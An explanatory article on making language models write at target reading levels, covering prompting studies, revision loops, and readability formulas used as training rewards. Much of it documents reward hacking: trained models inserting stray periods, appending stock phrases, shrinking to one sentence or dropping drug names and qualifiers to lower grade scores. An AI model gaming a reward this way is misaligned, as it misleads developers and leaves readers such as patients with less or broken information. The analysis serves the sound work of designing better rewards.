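Newer models still often miss a requested grade. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash to write passages on general topics, such as public transportation, at five levels of difficulty. The researchers graded each passage by averaging four formulas, including FKGL. Only 8 to 12 of each model's 38 passages fell within the requested range. The easiest passages, meant for grades 6 to 8, tended to be about two or three grades too easy. Those meant for grades 12 to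 14 averaged above grade 21.

RepQA's models made the opposite error when the target grade was high. The two studies used different subjects, prompts and scores, any of which could explain the disagreement. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed correction, such as asking for grade 8 to get grade 6. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) also found inconsistent changes in Flesch scores when GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for audiences of increasing expertise.

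The wording of the request can matter as much as the grade it names. Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication*, tried 36 prompts on 200 childhood conditions and symptoms, again averaging four formulas. These are the median results for four of them:

| Prompt to ChatGPT | Grade | Words |
|---|---|---|
| User is a sixth grader who needs help understanding the condition | 12.0 | 355 |
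| User is a physician explaining it to a sixth grader | 8.4 | 289 |
| ChatGPT is a "health literacy tool" explaining it to a sixth grader | 8.2 | 306 |
| The same tool, for a fifth grader, with basic words and short sentences | 7.4 | 114 |

The first three prompts named the sixth-grade reading level, but their results differ by almost four grades. One likely reason is that the first prompt described the reader's level but didn't explicitly ask for output at that level. The last prompt lowered the grade by only 0.8 compared with the one above it, but made the explanation 63 percent shorter. ChatGPT seems to have treated the request for short sentences partly as a request for a short answer.

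*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make models match each answer to the reading level of the question. The 400 questions were about eyes, came from YouTube comments, and were sorted into three broad levels by FRE. Without any instruction, agreement between the levels of the questions and answers was 0.22 to 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models were asked to infer the level themselves, their answers rarely matched it. When a program calculated the level and put it in the prompt, agreement rose to 0.94 for Gemini 3, 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.5.

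So these models can follow a broad target when the prompt states it. It is less clear that the target suits the person, because people often leave punctuation out of YouTube comments. Twenty-six of the questions had an FRE below zero. At 1.4 syllables per word, a score that low requires a sentence of more than 87 words. The program may have requested college-level answers for people who had only left out their periods, and some of the models' "wrong" guesses may have been better than the formula's.

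Language-model judges rated all three models above 95 percent for accuracy under every prompt. Completeness, which measured how many of the person's medical questions the answer addressed, fell from 2.91 to 2.80 out of 3 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 when the prompt included the calculated level.

### Measuring the text and trying again

A more reliable method is to measure the text and revise it until it meets the target grade. Amin and colleagues did this by choosing, from the 36 explanations of each condition, one close to the target. For the fifth- to sixth-grade level, the chosen texts had a median grade of 5.8 after editing. Three professors on the team corrected errors and added missing information, but left 93.5 percent of these texts unchanged. They also left 95 percent of the eleventh- to twelfth-grade texts unchanged, although those were typically more than three times as long.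 The professors evidently expected less detail from an easy text, so their approval doesn't mean that the two versions contained the same information.

Zhou and colleagues automated the revision with a program that calculates the text's grade level, asks the model to replace words or restructure sentences, and recalculates, for up to five rounds. This put 92.5 to 98.8 percent of texts in the requested range, usually within two rounds. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar retry system for questions about diabetes, which met its sixth-grade FKGL target 96.7 to 100 percent of the time.

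Such high success rates are unsurprising when a program keeps revising a text until its score passes. Zhou and colleagues say their result shows that they can control the formula's score, not how hard people find the text. They also warn that the easiest way to lower a grade is to delete a difficult name or a long number. Their program therefore compares each edit with the source and rejects it if too many names, numbers and keywords are missing. The accepted texts kept over 90 percent of these details by this measure. But the check can't detect changes in meaning, and would accept an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent".

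## Turning a readability formula into a training reward

A revision loop like Zhou and colleagues' has to score and rewrite every new text. A developer can instead turn the score into a training reward, so that the model learns to write at the right level on its first attempt. Small differences in the reward's form affect which shortcuts raise the reward.

### Why developers want such a reward

Developers usually train simplification models by imitation, using pairs of original and simplified texts. Such pairs are scarce because experts have to write the simplified versions. For *Health Text Simplification* (Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues, 2024), two cancer nurses and a nurse practitioner simplified 31 web pages on digestive cancers, which yielded 1,183 sentence pairs.

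The simplified texts are also often barely simpler than the originals. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024) used scientific abstracts paired with their authors' statements for non-specialists. *Medical Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning (TESLEA)* (Phatak, Savage and colleagues, 2022) used abstracts of medical reviews paired with plain language summaries.

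| Training pairs | Mean FKGL of originals | Mean FKGL of simplified texts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| Medical review abstracts | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| Cancer web pages | 8.5 | 7.4 |

Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained by imitation can't write more simply than its examples. This is slightly too strong, since their own imitation-trained model wrote about two grades more simply than the statements it learned from, though its average of grade 16.5 is still college level.

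Imitation also encourages copying, so a model trained on pairs of original and simplified sentences often repeats its input with trivial changes. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that 73 percent of the words in Newsela's simplified sentences came straight from the originals.

When the reward is a formula, developers can train a model on material that nobody has rewritten. Qiu and colleagues collected 36,060 health questions without answers, and Rahman and colleagues used 1,000 more web pages about cancer. The reward can also push a model to write at a lower grade level than any available example.

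In *Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), the model writes eight versions of a paragraph, and training favours those whose rewards are above the average. GRPO, a training algorithm used in several newer projects, applies the same principle. If a version with a stray period earns an above-average reward, training makes the model more likely to produce stray periods.

### Minimising the grade or aiming at a target

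The simplest reward, −FKGL, keeps rising as the grade level falls, even after further simplification stops helping any reader. Qiu and colleagues instead built their reward around −|FKGL − 6|, which is highest at grade 6 and falls by one point for each grade above or below it.

Stray periods in the 100-word passage from the first section affect the two rewards as follows:

| Stray periods | FKGL | Minimising reward | Target reward |
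|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| One in each sentence | 7.2 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Two in each sentence | 5.9 | −5.9 | −0.1 |
| Three in each sentence | 5.2 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| After every word | 3.7 | −3.7 | −2.3 |

Because of the target, a third period in each sentence lowers the reward, but the trick still works. A genuine rewrite with 12-word sentences and 143 syllables per 100 words would get −0.04, while the original with two stray periods per sentence gets −0.11, so training would barely favor the rewrite.

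Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, wanted one model that could summarise news at whatever FRE the user requested. Their reward is a bell curve centred on the requested score:

Reward = exp(−(FRE − target)² ÷ 200)

A summary that hits the target gets a reward of 1. One that misses by 5 points gets 0.88, by 10 points 0.61, and by 20 points 0.14. The curve is designed so that small misses reduce the reward only a little and large ones disproportionately more. Its width is set to match the paper's reading levels, which each span 20 points.

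A target FRE limits gaming only if the trick can overshoot it. With a target of 70, the 100-word passage starts with a reward of 0.17. Adding a period after every word raises its FRE to 70.5 and its reward to almost exactly 1. The passage's words are too long for extra periods to push its FRE well past 70, so the version with a period after every word earns the highest reward.

Laban and colleagues made the target depend on the original text. They first aimed for a drop of four grades everywhere, but Newsela's editors had simplified hard paragraphs much more than easy ones. The team fitted lines to the editors' changes and used them to set the target:

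| FKGL of the original | Target drop in grades |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0.1 |
| 4 to 12 | 0.5 × FKGL − 1.9 |
| 12 or above | 0.8 × FKGL − 5.6 |

A paragraph at grade 8 should therefore drop by 2.1 grades, and one at grade 14 by 5.6. This part of the reward runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the drop matches the target. For the 100-word passage, the target drop is 3.6 grades. Adding one stray period to each sentence lowers the grade by 3.9, so the output would receive nearly the maximum for this part.

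Phatak and colleagues' system, TESLEA, compares the FKGL of its output with that of the human-written plain language summary. The reward is the relative difference between the two, so it keeps rising as the output's FKGL drops below the summary's.

Rahman and colleagues adapted this approach for text about cancer. Their formula contains a target of grade 6.5:

Reward = sigmoid((6.5 − FKGL) ÷ 6.5)

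The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A text at grade 11.1 gets 0.33, one at 6.5 gets 0.50, and one at 3.7 gets 0.61. Because the reward keeps rising as the grade falls below the 6.5 target, it encourages the model to minimise the grade rather than match the target.

*RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the BioLaySumm 2024 contest, borrows the bell curve from Ribeiro and colleagues, but its published equation subtracts the curve from 1, so a text that hit the target would get 0. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who implemented the equation as printed would train a model away from the target.

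### Terms for meaning, fluency and word choice

Laban and colleagues trained a model with a reward that had no term for fluency. Its version of a news story about a Mars rover began "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". The model had learned in training to insert stray periods like the ones Tanprasert and Kauchak added deliberately. When the team instead removed the term for preserving content, the output no longer mentioned Mars.

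The full reward has two measures of fluency. The first uses a language model to estimate how probable the new paragraph is compared with the original, so broken sentences lose points. Because this language model stays fixed, the system being trained can learn to exploit its weaknesses, for example by changing capital letters. The team therefore added the second measure, a model that learns to tell real paragraphs from generated ones, and retrained it as the system changed.

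To measure preserved content, Laban and colleagues blank out about 40 percent of the original's words and have another model fill them in after reading the simplification. The more blanks it fills correctly, the higher the score. Human simplifications averaged about 0.76 out of 1. Phatak and colleagues used a measure that takes less computation. They converted the output and the human summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. This can detect whether two texts share a topic, but it may miss a dropped "not".

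FKGL scores short words as easy even when they are rare, so both teams also rewarded common words, by comparing the average frequency of the words the system added with that of the words it removed. Rahman and colleagues dropped this part of the reward because it would penalise medical words that are rare but important. They instead tried adding a classifier, trained on the nurses' work, to estimate the probability that a text is a simplified version. It classified 75 percent of examples it had not seen in training correctly, so its estimates are informative but far from reliable.

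Qiu and colleagues penalised medical vocabulary directly. Their reward is:

Reward = −(α × |FKGL − 6| + β × share of medical terms + γ × trivial)

The medical terms come from a list of 2,058 entries in a Harvard dictionary. "Trivial" is 1 for a trivial answer and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ are weights the developer chooses. No part of the reward measures whether the answer is correct or complete.

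Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with separate rewards for short sentences and common words, to give more weight to vocabulary. In one version, shortening the average sentence by ten words raised the reward as much as making the average word about 28 percent more frequent.

### Adding or multiplying the terms

Suppose output A scores 0.9 for simplicity and 0.1 for preserving meaning, while output B scores 0.5 for both. The usual ways of combining the scores give very different results:

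| Method | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 |

When a reward averages its terms, a high simplicity score can compensate for lost meaning. Laban and colleagues therefore multiplied their terms, so that one very low score makes the whole reward low. Rahman and colleagues first tried weighted averages, as in TESLEA, but these performed worse and gave inconsistent results as the settings changed, so they switched to the harmonic mean.

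Multiplying the terms has its own risk, because a flaw in any one of them can wipe out the reward for a good output. In *Keep it Simple*, the word-frequency term is highest when the added words score 0.4 points higher than the removed ones on an eight-point scale, and it falls to 0 when the difference reaches 0.8. By the paper's figures, "vigorous" scores 3.54 and "strong" scores 5.23, so a rewrite that only replaced "vigorous" with "strong" would get a total reward of 0.

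Xu, Shen and colleagues, in *Team XSZ at BioLaySumm2025*, added eight scores, most or all of which the contest used to rank its entries:

Reward = AlignScore + SummaC + ROUGE-L + BERTScore + LENS − α × (FKGL + Dale-Chall + Coleman-Liau)

AlignScore and SummaC check facts against the source article, ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure similarity to a human summary, and LENS rates the simplification. The team rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 so that scores with large values, such as FKGL, wouldn't dominate.

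This is a sensible way to prepare for a contest, but it turns the test into the training objective. If α were 1, the three formulas would make up three-eighths of the reward, compared with a quarter of the contest ranking. Because the reward is a sum, easy wording can also offset a factual error.

### Guards against shortcuts

Some shortcuts are easier to block with a rule than with another score. Laban and colleagues set the whole reward to 0 if the output was shorter than 60 percent or longer than 150 percent of the original's length. Human-written simplifications stayed within these limits 98 percent of the time.

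In the previous section's example, the anticoagulant instructions had 40 words and the version with no safety warnings had 11, so this rule would give that version a reward of 0. But a version that dropped only the instruction to call the clinic about bleeding would have 30 words and pass.

A second rule in *Keep it Simple* sets the reward to 0 if the output contains a name that isn't in the original. It catches many invented facts, but it also rejects a helpful change from "La Paz" to "Bolivia". Qiu and colleagues deduct a fixed amount for trivial answers, which could otherwise get an excellent grade-level score with almost no content. Wang and colleagues give a fixed low score to any unfinished output.

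The most general guard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The training program compares the model's probabilities for each next word with those of a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. It then subtracts a cost:

Training reward = score − β × KL

Wang and colleagues explain that without this penalty, a model rewarded for common words could repeat "is" over and over. The frozen copy would almost never write that, so the penalty would be large. They started β at 0.2 and let the program adjust it between 0.15 and 0.25, depending on how far the model had drifted.

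Suppose the frozen copy would put a period at some point in the middle of a sentence once in 1,000 times, while the model in training always does. The KL at that point is ln(1,000), or 6.9, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is 1.4. The first stray period in the 100-word passage raises the target reward by 1.3, so adding it slightly lowers the reward after the penalty. If the frozen copy would have put a period there once in 100 times, the penalty would be 0.9, and adding the period would raise the reward after the penalty.

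The right β therefore depends on the scale of the reward and on how the model writes before training. The penalty also applies to good changes, such as choosing a plain word that the frozen copy rarely used. A high β protects the original model's grammar but preserves more of its jargon.

Phatak and colleagues kept TESLEA close to human writing in another way, by training it on a mixture of the reward and ordinary imitation. The imitation again requires paired texts.

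### How the main designs performed

*Keep it Simple* used GPT-2, TESLEA used BART, and the cancer project used Llama 2 and Llama 3. These models are much weaker than current chatbots, so the absolute results are mainly of historical interest, but the projects are still useful for seeing how the form of a reward affects the text.

Laban and colleagues reported that their model lowered the FKGL of every test paragraph, while Newsela's editors lowered it in 87 percent. But Lexile, a commercial readability score that wasn't part of the reward, improved for 72 percent of the model's paragraphs, compared with 79 percent of the editors'. The model outperformed the editors only on the formula it had trained on. It also preserved less content, scoring 0.64 on the fill-in-the-blank measure against the editors' 0.75.

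TESLEA's outputs averaged grade 11.8, compared with 13.5 for a version trained only by imitation and 13.1 for the human summaries. In a sample of 50 texts, its outputs were about half as long as the human summaries, so some of the improvement may have come from omitting content. Three experts rated its factual accuracy 3.8 out of 5. One recurring error was a false statement about how recent the evidence was. The model learned this from the human summaries, which often include such a statement even though the abstract doesn't.

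In the cancer project, the original test sentences averaged grade 8.1. Llama 3 8B, trained with the FKGL and classifier rewards, produced text at grade 8.2, so by the formula it made the text no easier. But its SARI rose from 25 to 55, which suggests that it had learned the nurses' style. The sigmoid may explain why FKGL didn't improve, since going from grade 8.2 to 6.5 raises that part of the reward only from 0.43 to 0.50, while the classifier's part can change much more. When a reward for similar meaning replaced the classifier, the model reached grade 7.4, but its SARI fell to 20.

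Ribeiro and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a cost. They began with a model that they had already trained to follow requests for an FRE score, then applied reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared the summaries, and the researchers converted their choices into ratings similar to those of chess players, starting at 25. Each cell shows the result before and after reinforcement learning:

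| Requested FRE | Actual FRE | Readability rating | Informativeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67.6 → 77.8 | 33.4 → 34.7 | 21.2 → 7.9 |
| 70 | 57.7 → 64.7 | 23.3 → 31.1 | 29.0 → 21.8 |
| 50 | 48.4 → 53.5 | 22.8 → 29.5 | 31.9 → 23.7 |
| 30 | 41.1 → 43.8 | 25.4 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 26.1 |

For the easiest summaries, FRE improved by ten points, but people found them hardly more readable and much less informative. When the request was for harder text, with an FRE of 30, training also made the summaries easier on average, moving them away from the target. The model seems to have learned partly to write more simply whatever the request.

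Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a reward based only on readability risks incoherent text. Adding a measure of similarity to the source article to the reward raised the summaries' similarity scores, but their scores on a separate automatic check of factual accuracy stayed between 0.64 and 0.65.

The BioLaySumm 2025 entry reported improvements on every metric after reinforcement learning, with FKGL falling from 12.6 to 11.8 and both factuality scores rising. But the reward included all of these scores. The "before" figures also seem to combine two systems, since the readability scores match one of the team's entries and the factuality scores match the other. The comparison therefore can't show how much reinforcement learning helped. Ji and colleagues, who rewarded only readability, lowered the average FKGL from 12.8 to 12.7.

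### Rewards that avoid formulas

The first well-known reward for simplification was a weighted sum of scores for SARI, fluency and similarity to the original sentence, with no readability formula. Zhang and Lapata used it to train Dress, one of the systems whose output Tanprasert and Kauchak later damaged by adding stray periods. SARI works best with several human simplifications of each sentence, but most training sets have only one. If that one is poor, the model gets rewarded for matching its mistakes. Zhang and Lapata partly corrected for this by also calculating SARI with the output and the human version swapped.

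The need for references remains a problem in newer work. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) used SARI as their reward. They would have preferred one that needs no references, but knew of none for Catalan. They trained on an English collection of 2,000 sentences, each with ten crowdsourced simplifications, and on machine translations of it into Catalan and Spanish.

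SARI also had a loophole. The untrained model often kept writing after finishing the simplification, and the extra text tended to raise its SARI because some of the added words matched the reference. The team therefore multiplied the reward by a length penalty. Outputs up to five words longer than the reference are not penalized. Beyond that, the multiplier is exp(−4 × extra words ÷ reference length), so ten extra words on a 20-word reference reduce the reward by 86 percent. Another penalty applies to outputs that copy the original.

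The penalty reduced the share of outputs that were too long from almost half at the start of training to at most 5 percent by the end. Simplification improved less. Training on the English data raised SARI from 43.3 to 44.5 on a separate set of expert-written Catalan simplifications. The models trained on the translated data showed no significant change, perhaps because translation had altered how simple the sentences were.

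Other projects replace the formula with a measure of whether the text suits a language learner. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a trained model estimates the difficulty of each sentence, and the reward falls as that estimate gets further from the target difficulty. *Right at My Level* (2026) rewards a model for raising the share of words that a learner at a given level should know, and also for writing coherently and preserving the original meaning.

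Stray periods can't improve that vocabulary score, and it can be computed without reference simplifications. It requires a list of words graded by level, though, and any word missing from the list counts as too hard.

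## What models learned from readability rewards

Two projects have published enough detail to show how a readability reward changed a model's writing. Wang and colleagues trained one model to rewrite scientific abstracts, and Qiu and colleagues trained three to answer health questions. All four models learned to write text that scored at lower grade levels, but they also learned ways to lower the score that don't help readers, such as ending an abstract with "All rights reserved" or leaving facts out of a health answer.

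### Abstracts reduced to one sentence

Wang and colleagues started with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. An earlier project had trained it by imitation on 3,030 pairs of abstracts and authors' statements from the science journal *PNAS*. The prompt asked for a plain-English version of the abstract for middle school students. The team set aside 200 abstracts to monitor training and another 200 for the final test.

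In pilot runs, the only reward was a low score on the Automated Readability Index (ARI):

ARI = 4.71 × (characters ÷ words) + 0.5 × (words ÷ sentences) − 21.43

The outputs shrank, sometimes to a single sentence. ARI doesn't measure how much a text covers, so one short, plain sentence about a study can score better than a full summary, and each additional sentence risks adding a technical term. The KL penalty, which discourages word choices that the starting model would rarely make, may also have favored shorter outputs. The penalty is a sum over the whole output, so it tends to be smaller when the output is shorter.

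The team also ran a longer experiment with the ARI reward and reported results from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before training became unstable. Its outputs averaged grade 12.6, compared with 15.5 before reinforcement learning. The average sentence shrank from 20.6 words to 16.4, which accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.9 grades under ARI's weights. The words became slightly shorter but not significantly more common, so a reader who didn't know the technical terms in the old version would probably still find many of them in the new one.

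### Separate rewards for words and sentences

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced ARI with two terms:

Reward = 4.0 × word familiarity − w × words per sentence

A word's familiarity is the natural logarithm of how often it occurs per billion words of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" is about 90 times as common. The reward subtracts 10 from each familiarity score and counts familiarity scores below 10 as zero, so replacing one rare word with a slightly less rare one does not increase the reward.

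The team trained four versions with different values of w, the weight on sentence length:

| Training | ARI | FKGL | Words per sentence | Word familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| ARI reward | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Two terms, w = 0.05 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Two terms, w = 0.08 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 20.2 | 12.5 |
| Two terms, w = 0.1 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
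| Two terms, w = 0.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

The version with w at 0.2 reached almost the same grade as the ARI model but used more familiar words. Its words were on average about 1.6 times as common in Wikipedia as those of the imitation-trained model. It used 99 words from a list of 1,517 basic English words for every 100 words outside the list, compared with 84 for the ARI model and 77 for the imitation-trained one.

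Shorter sentences still account for about half of this version's three-grade improvement. With w at 0.05, the sentences didn't get shorter, and the two-grade improvement came entirely from word choice. A developer who wants plainer vocabulary might reasonably prefer the 0.05 version, although its grade is worse.

Wang and colleagues describe their best result as a drop of about six grades, from postgraduate to high school level. The earlier imitation training accounted for 3.4 of those grades. The "high school" label also depends on the formula, since an FKGL of 14.0 is college level by the paper's own guide.

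Reinforcement learning changed few words. The imitation-trained model would have chosen about 90 percent of the same tokens (words or parts of words) as the version with w at 0.2, and 94 percent of the same tokens as the ARI model. The two-term versions differed most from the imitation-trained model near the ends of their outputs. Wang and colleagues think this is where the models cut repetitive claims about a study's importance, but stock phrases at the end of the text could produce the same pattern.

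The published token counts also complicate the link between length and lost content. If they cover all 200 test abstracts, the ARI model's outputs averaged 193 tokens, compared with 135 for the version with w set to 0.2. Yet the ARI model often left its text unfinished, even though the training gave unfinished outputs a fixed low score. Outputs were limited to 241 tokens, so longer ones were more likely to stop mid-sentence.

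### Stopping before the collapse

The team also tried setting w to 0.5 in pilot runs, the same weight ARI gives sentence length. Training collapsed after a few hundred steps, as it consistently did with ARI. The two rewards measure words differently, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but Wang and colleagues also blame the large incentive for short sentences.

Before they collapsed, the models began ending their outputs with stock phrases. "(show more)" and "All rights reserved." first appeared during reinforcement learning. "(PsycINFO Database Record)" was already in some of the imitation-trained model's outputs, probably because it was in Gemma's original training data. It became more common during reinforcement learning.

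Phrases such as "All rights reserved." lower the score because a formula counts each one as a very short sentence. Suppose a summary has eight sentences of 20 words each. Adding that phrase lowers the average sentence length to 18.1 words and the ARI by about 0.9 grades.

The KL penalty didn't prevent this. The program adjusted the penalty's weight, β, to keep the model's drift from its starting version near 8 units. At that drift, with β at 0.2, the penalty is 1.6 points. A model can offset it by shortening its average sentence by eight words when w is 0.2, or by just over three words when w is 0.5. The program could raise β by at most 0.2 percent per update, so moving it from 0.2 to its ceiling of 0.25 took at least 112 updates. Stock phrases may also add little to the penalty, because a model trained on web pages already gives them some probability.

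Wang and colleagues therefore relied on stopping training early. On the monitoring abstracts, the grade level usually settled for a while and then fell quickly. At about the same time, word familiarity began to vary much more between sentences, because stock phrases use very different vocabulary from the science around them. A standard deviation in word familiarity above about 0.6 meant that these phrases were accumulating. The team chose the checkpoint just before this happened, also considering how well the text kept its meaning. They tried adding the standard deviation to the reward, with limited success.

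Early stopping produced usable models, but the published scores come from the best points in selected runs, so they don't show what a developer would get by training for a fixed number of steps. Early stopping also didn't remove the problem completely, because stock phrases were still the main flaw in the two-term versions' outputs.

### The manual check on ten abstracts

Three team members read 5 percent of the test outputs, or ten abstracts per model. They rated language, faithfulness and completeness as good, acceptable or poor, and found no invented facts. But with only ten outputs per model, finding none is compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent.

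The standards for "acceptable" were also fairly loose. A text could end with a stock phrase, and it could leave out any one of the context, purpose, findings or conclusions. A claim that the raters couldn't verify after 15 minutes of searching could still count as acceptable if they found no error in it. The raters were a librarian, a computational linguist and an information scientist, while the abstracts came from eight fields, including chemistry, ecology and mathematics. The raters settled disagreements by discussion and later regretted not measuring how often they had disagreed.

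Wang and colleagues give an example of what such a check can miss. One abstract reports that high concentrations of zinc inhibit the outward movement of the voltage sensor in a cell channel. The simplified version is "At high levels, it also prevents the channel's parts from moving." It omits "outward", so a reader can't tell whether zinc also affects inward movement. "Prevents" is also stronger than "inhibits". The raters weren't sure whether the omission distorted the finding, and in such cases they accepted a text that kept the general meaning.

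### RepQA's trained models

In *RephQA*, the first version of the RepQA paper, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and BioMistral-7B, a model with extra medical training. Their reward favored grade 6 answers with few medical terms. It subtracted one point for each grade away from the target and 50 points for a trivial answer. A language model decided which answers were trivial, such as those that only rephrased the question. An answer with one useful fact could pass this check even if it left out many others.

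The team trained with both ordinary GRPO and its own variant, token-adapted GRPO. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer an equal share of the credit or penalty. Token-adapted GRPO gives tokens in medical terms three times the weight of other tokens when it distributes the jargon score. In a 100-token answer with four such tokens, each of the four gets about 2.8 times the average share, and every other token gets about 0.9 times.

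The table compares the trained models with two baselines. The unprompted model simply answered the question. The prompted model had instructions to write at a fifth-grade level, limit jargon and use about 63 tokens. Accuracy comes from RepQA's multiple-choice test. The figures are averages over all 533 questions, calculated from the published results for each type of question:

| Model and version | FKGL | Medical terms (%) | Accuracy (%) |
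|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, unprompted | 8.4 | 5.1 | 75.6 |
| LLaMA, prompted | 6.0 | 3.5 | 77.7 |
| LLaMA, ordinary GRPO | 5.6 | 3.7 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA, token-adapted GRPO | 5.8 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Qwen, unprompted | 9.1 | 4.3 | 84.6 |
| Qwen, prompted | 4.4 | 3.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, ordinary GRPO | 5.8 | 2.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen, token-adapted GRPO | 5.4 | 1.0 | 79.5 |
| BioMistral, unprompted | 9.8 | 4.9 | 72.0 |
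| BioMistral, prompted | 6.5 | 4.6 | 75.4 |
| BioMistral, ordinary GRPO | 4.6 | 2.1 | 73.4 |
| BioMistral, token-adapted GRPO | 4.7 | 1.0 | 69.4 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that training improved readability while maintaining accuracy. Whether that is true depends on the model and the baseline. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and training | Compared with unprompted | Compared with prompted |
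|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary | −1.5 | −3.6 |
| LLaMA, token-adapted | −4.5 | −6.6 |
| Qwen, ordinary | −5.4 | +5.1 |
| Qwen, token-adapted | −5.1 | +5.4 |
| BioMistral, ordinary | +1.3 | −2.1 |
| BioMistral, token-adapted | −2.6 | −6.0 |

With 533 questions, changes of one or two points could easily be chance, but larger ones are less likely to be. Token-adapted training lowered accuracy in all three models compared with the unprompted versions.

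Comparing a trained model with its unprompted baseline shows what its answers lose when it learns to write more simply. The comparison with the prompted baseline is usually more practical for developers, because it shows whether training works better than prompting. It did for Qwen, whose prompted answers were much simpler than the target and lost 10.5 points of accuracy. The prompt's request for very short answers may explain much of that loss. Training brought the grade level close to 6 and recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

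For LLaMA, the prompt worked better than training. With the prompt, it wrote at a grade 6.0 level and had the highest accuracy of the four versions. Only the token-adapted method, not ordinary training, reduced jargon further, and it lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. For BioMistral, the prompt's advantage came almost entirely from the advice questions, on which accuracy was 67.9 percent without the prompt, 80.5 percent with it and 71.1 percent after ordinary training.

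Qiu and colleagues report an accuracy difference of only 0.3 percent between the two training methods, but their table shows ordinary training ahead by an average of 2.2 points. Nearly all of that gap comes from LLaMA and BioMistral. Removing more jargon seems to have made those two models lose some of the facts.

BioMistral also ended up further from grade 6 after training than with the prompt, even though the reward had a target. Medical terms tend to be long, so removing them also lowers FKGL. If the reward counted jargon in percentage points, halving BioMistral's share of medical terms raised the reward more than overshooting the target lowered it.

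### How a drug list disappears

The content missing from the trained models' answers included whole classes of cholesterol drugs. An invented example shows why the reward favours such omissions:

| Answer | FKGL | Distance from grade 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Statins are the most common drugs for high cholesterol. If they do not work well enough, your doctor may add ezetimibe, a fibrate or a bile acid resin. | 7.1 | 1.1 |
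| Statins are the most common drugs for high cholesterol. If they do not work well enough, your doctor may add another drug. | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Statins are the most common drugs for high cholesterol. | 6.3 | 0.3 |

The third answer gets the best grade-level reward, and both shorter answers contain less jargon. Neither is trivial or false. A patient who can't take statins would learn from the second answer that other drugs exist, but not what to ask about. The third answer doesn't mention other drugs.

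A better rewrite would keep the names and explain them, but this reward discourages that because the names count as jargon and the reward doesn't measure how informative the explanation is.

### Broken text and fluent omissions

These experiments produced two kinds of failure. Some outputs are broken in ways a reader can notice without seeing the source. Others read well but contain less information than they should, which a reader can detect only by comparing them with the source.

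FKGL, BERTScore and a question-answering check like RepQA's detect different failures. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, in context, into a list of numbers. It matches each word in the output with the most similar word in a human-written reference, then matches each reference word with the most similar output word, and combines the two average similarities.

Researchers have tested few of these combinations directly, so most entries in the next two tables follow from how the measures work. The tables include the stray periods that Laban and colleagues' model learned to insert. For broken text:

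| Failure | Sign | FKGL | BERTScore | Question-answering check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray periods | Fragments without verbs, and far more split sentences than in human rewrites | Improves | Changes little | Usually misses it, because the facts are still there |
| Stock phrases at the end | The same closing words in many outputs | Improves | Changes little | Misses it |
| Unfinished text | No final punctuation, or a length at the limit | Changes little | Changes little if most of the text is there | Catches it if the answer was in the missing part |
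| Collapse to one sentence | A sudden fall in length during training | Usually improves | Should fall | Usually catches it |

For fluent text that says less:

| Failure | Sign | FKGL | BERTScore | Question-answering check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening | Topics in the source that don't appear in the output | Often improves | May fall a little | Catches it if a question covers a missing topic |
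| Dropped qualifier | Missing words such as "outward", "may" or "not" | Changes little | Changes little | Catches it only if the answer depends on that word |
| Collapsed list | "Another drug" or "other options" in place of names | Often improves | May fall a little | Catches it only if a question asks about a missing item |

FKGL detects none of the seven. A developer could treat a sudden improvement in FKGL as a warning, as Wang and colleagues did with ARI, but the final score alone doesn't distinguish a good rewrite from a broken one.

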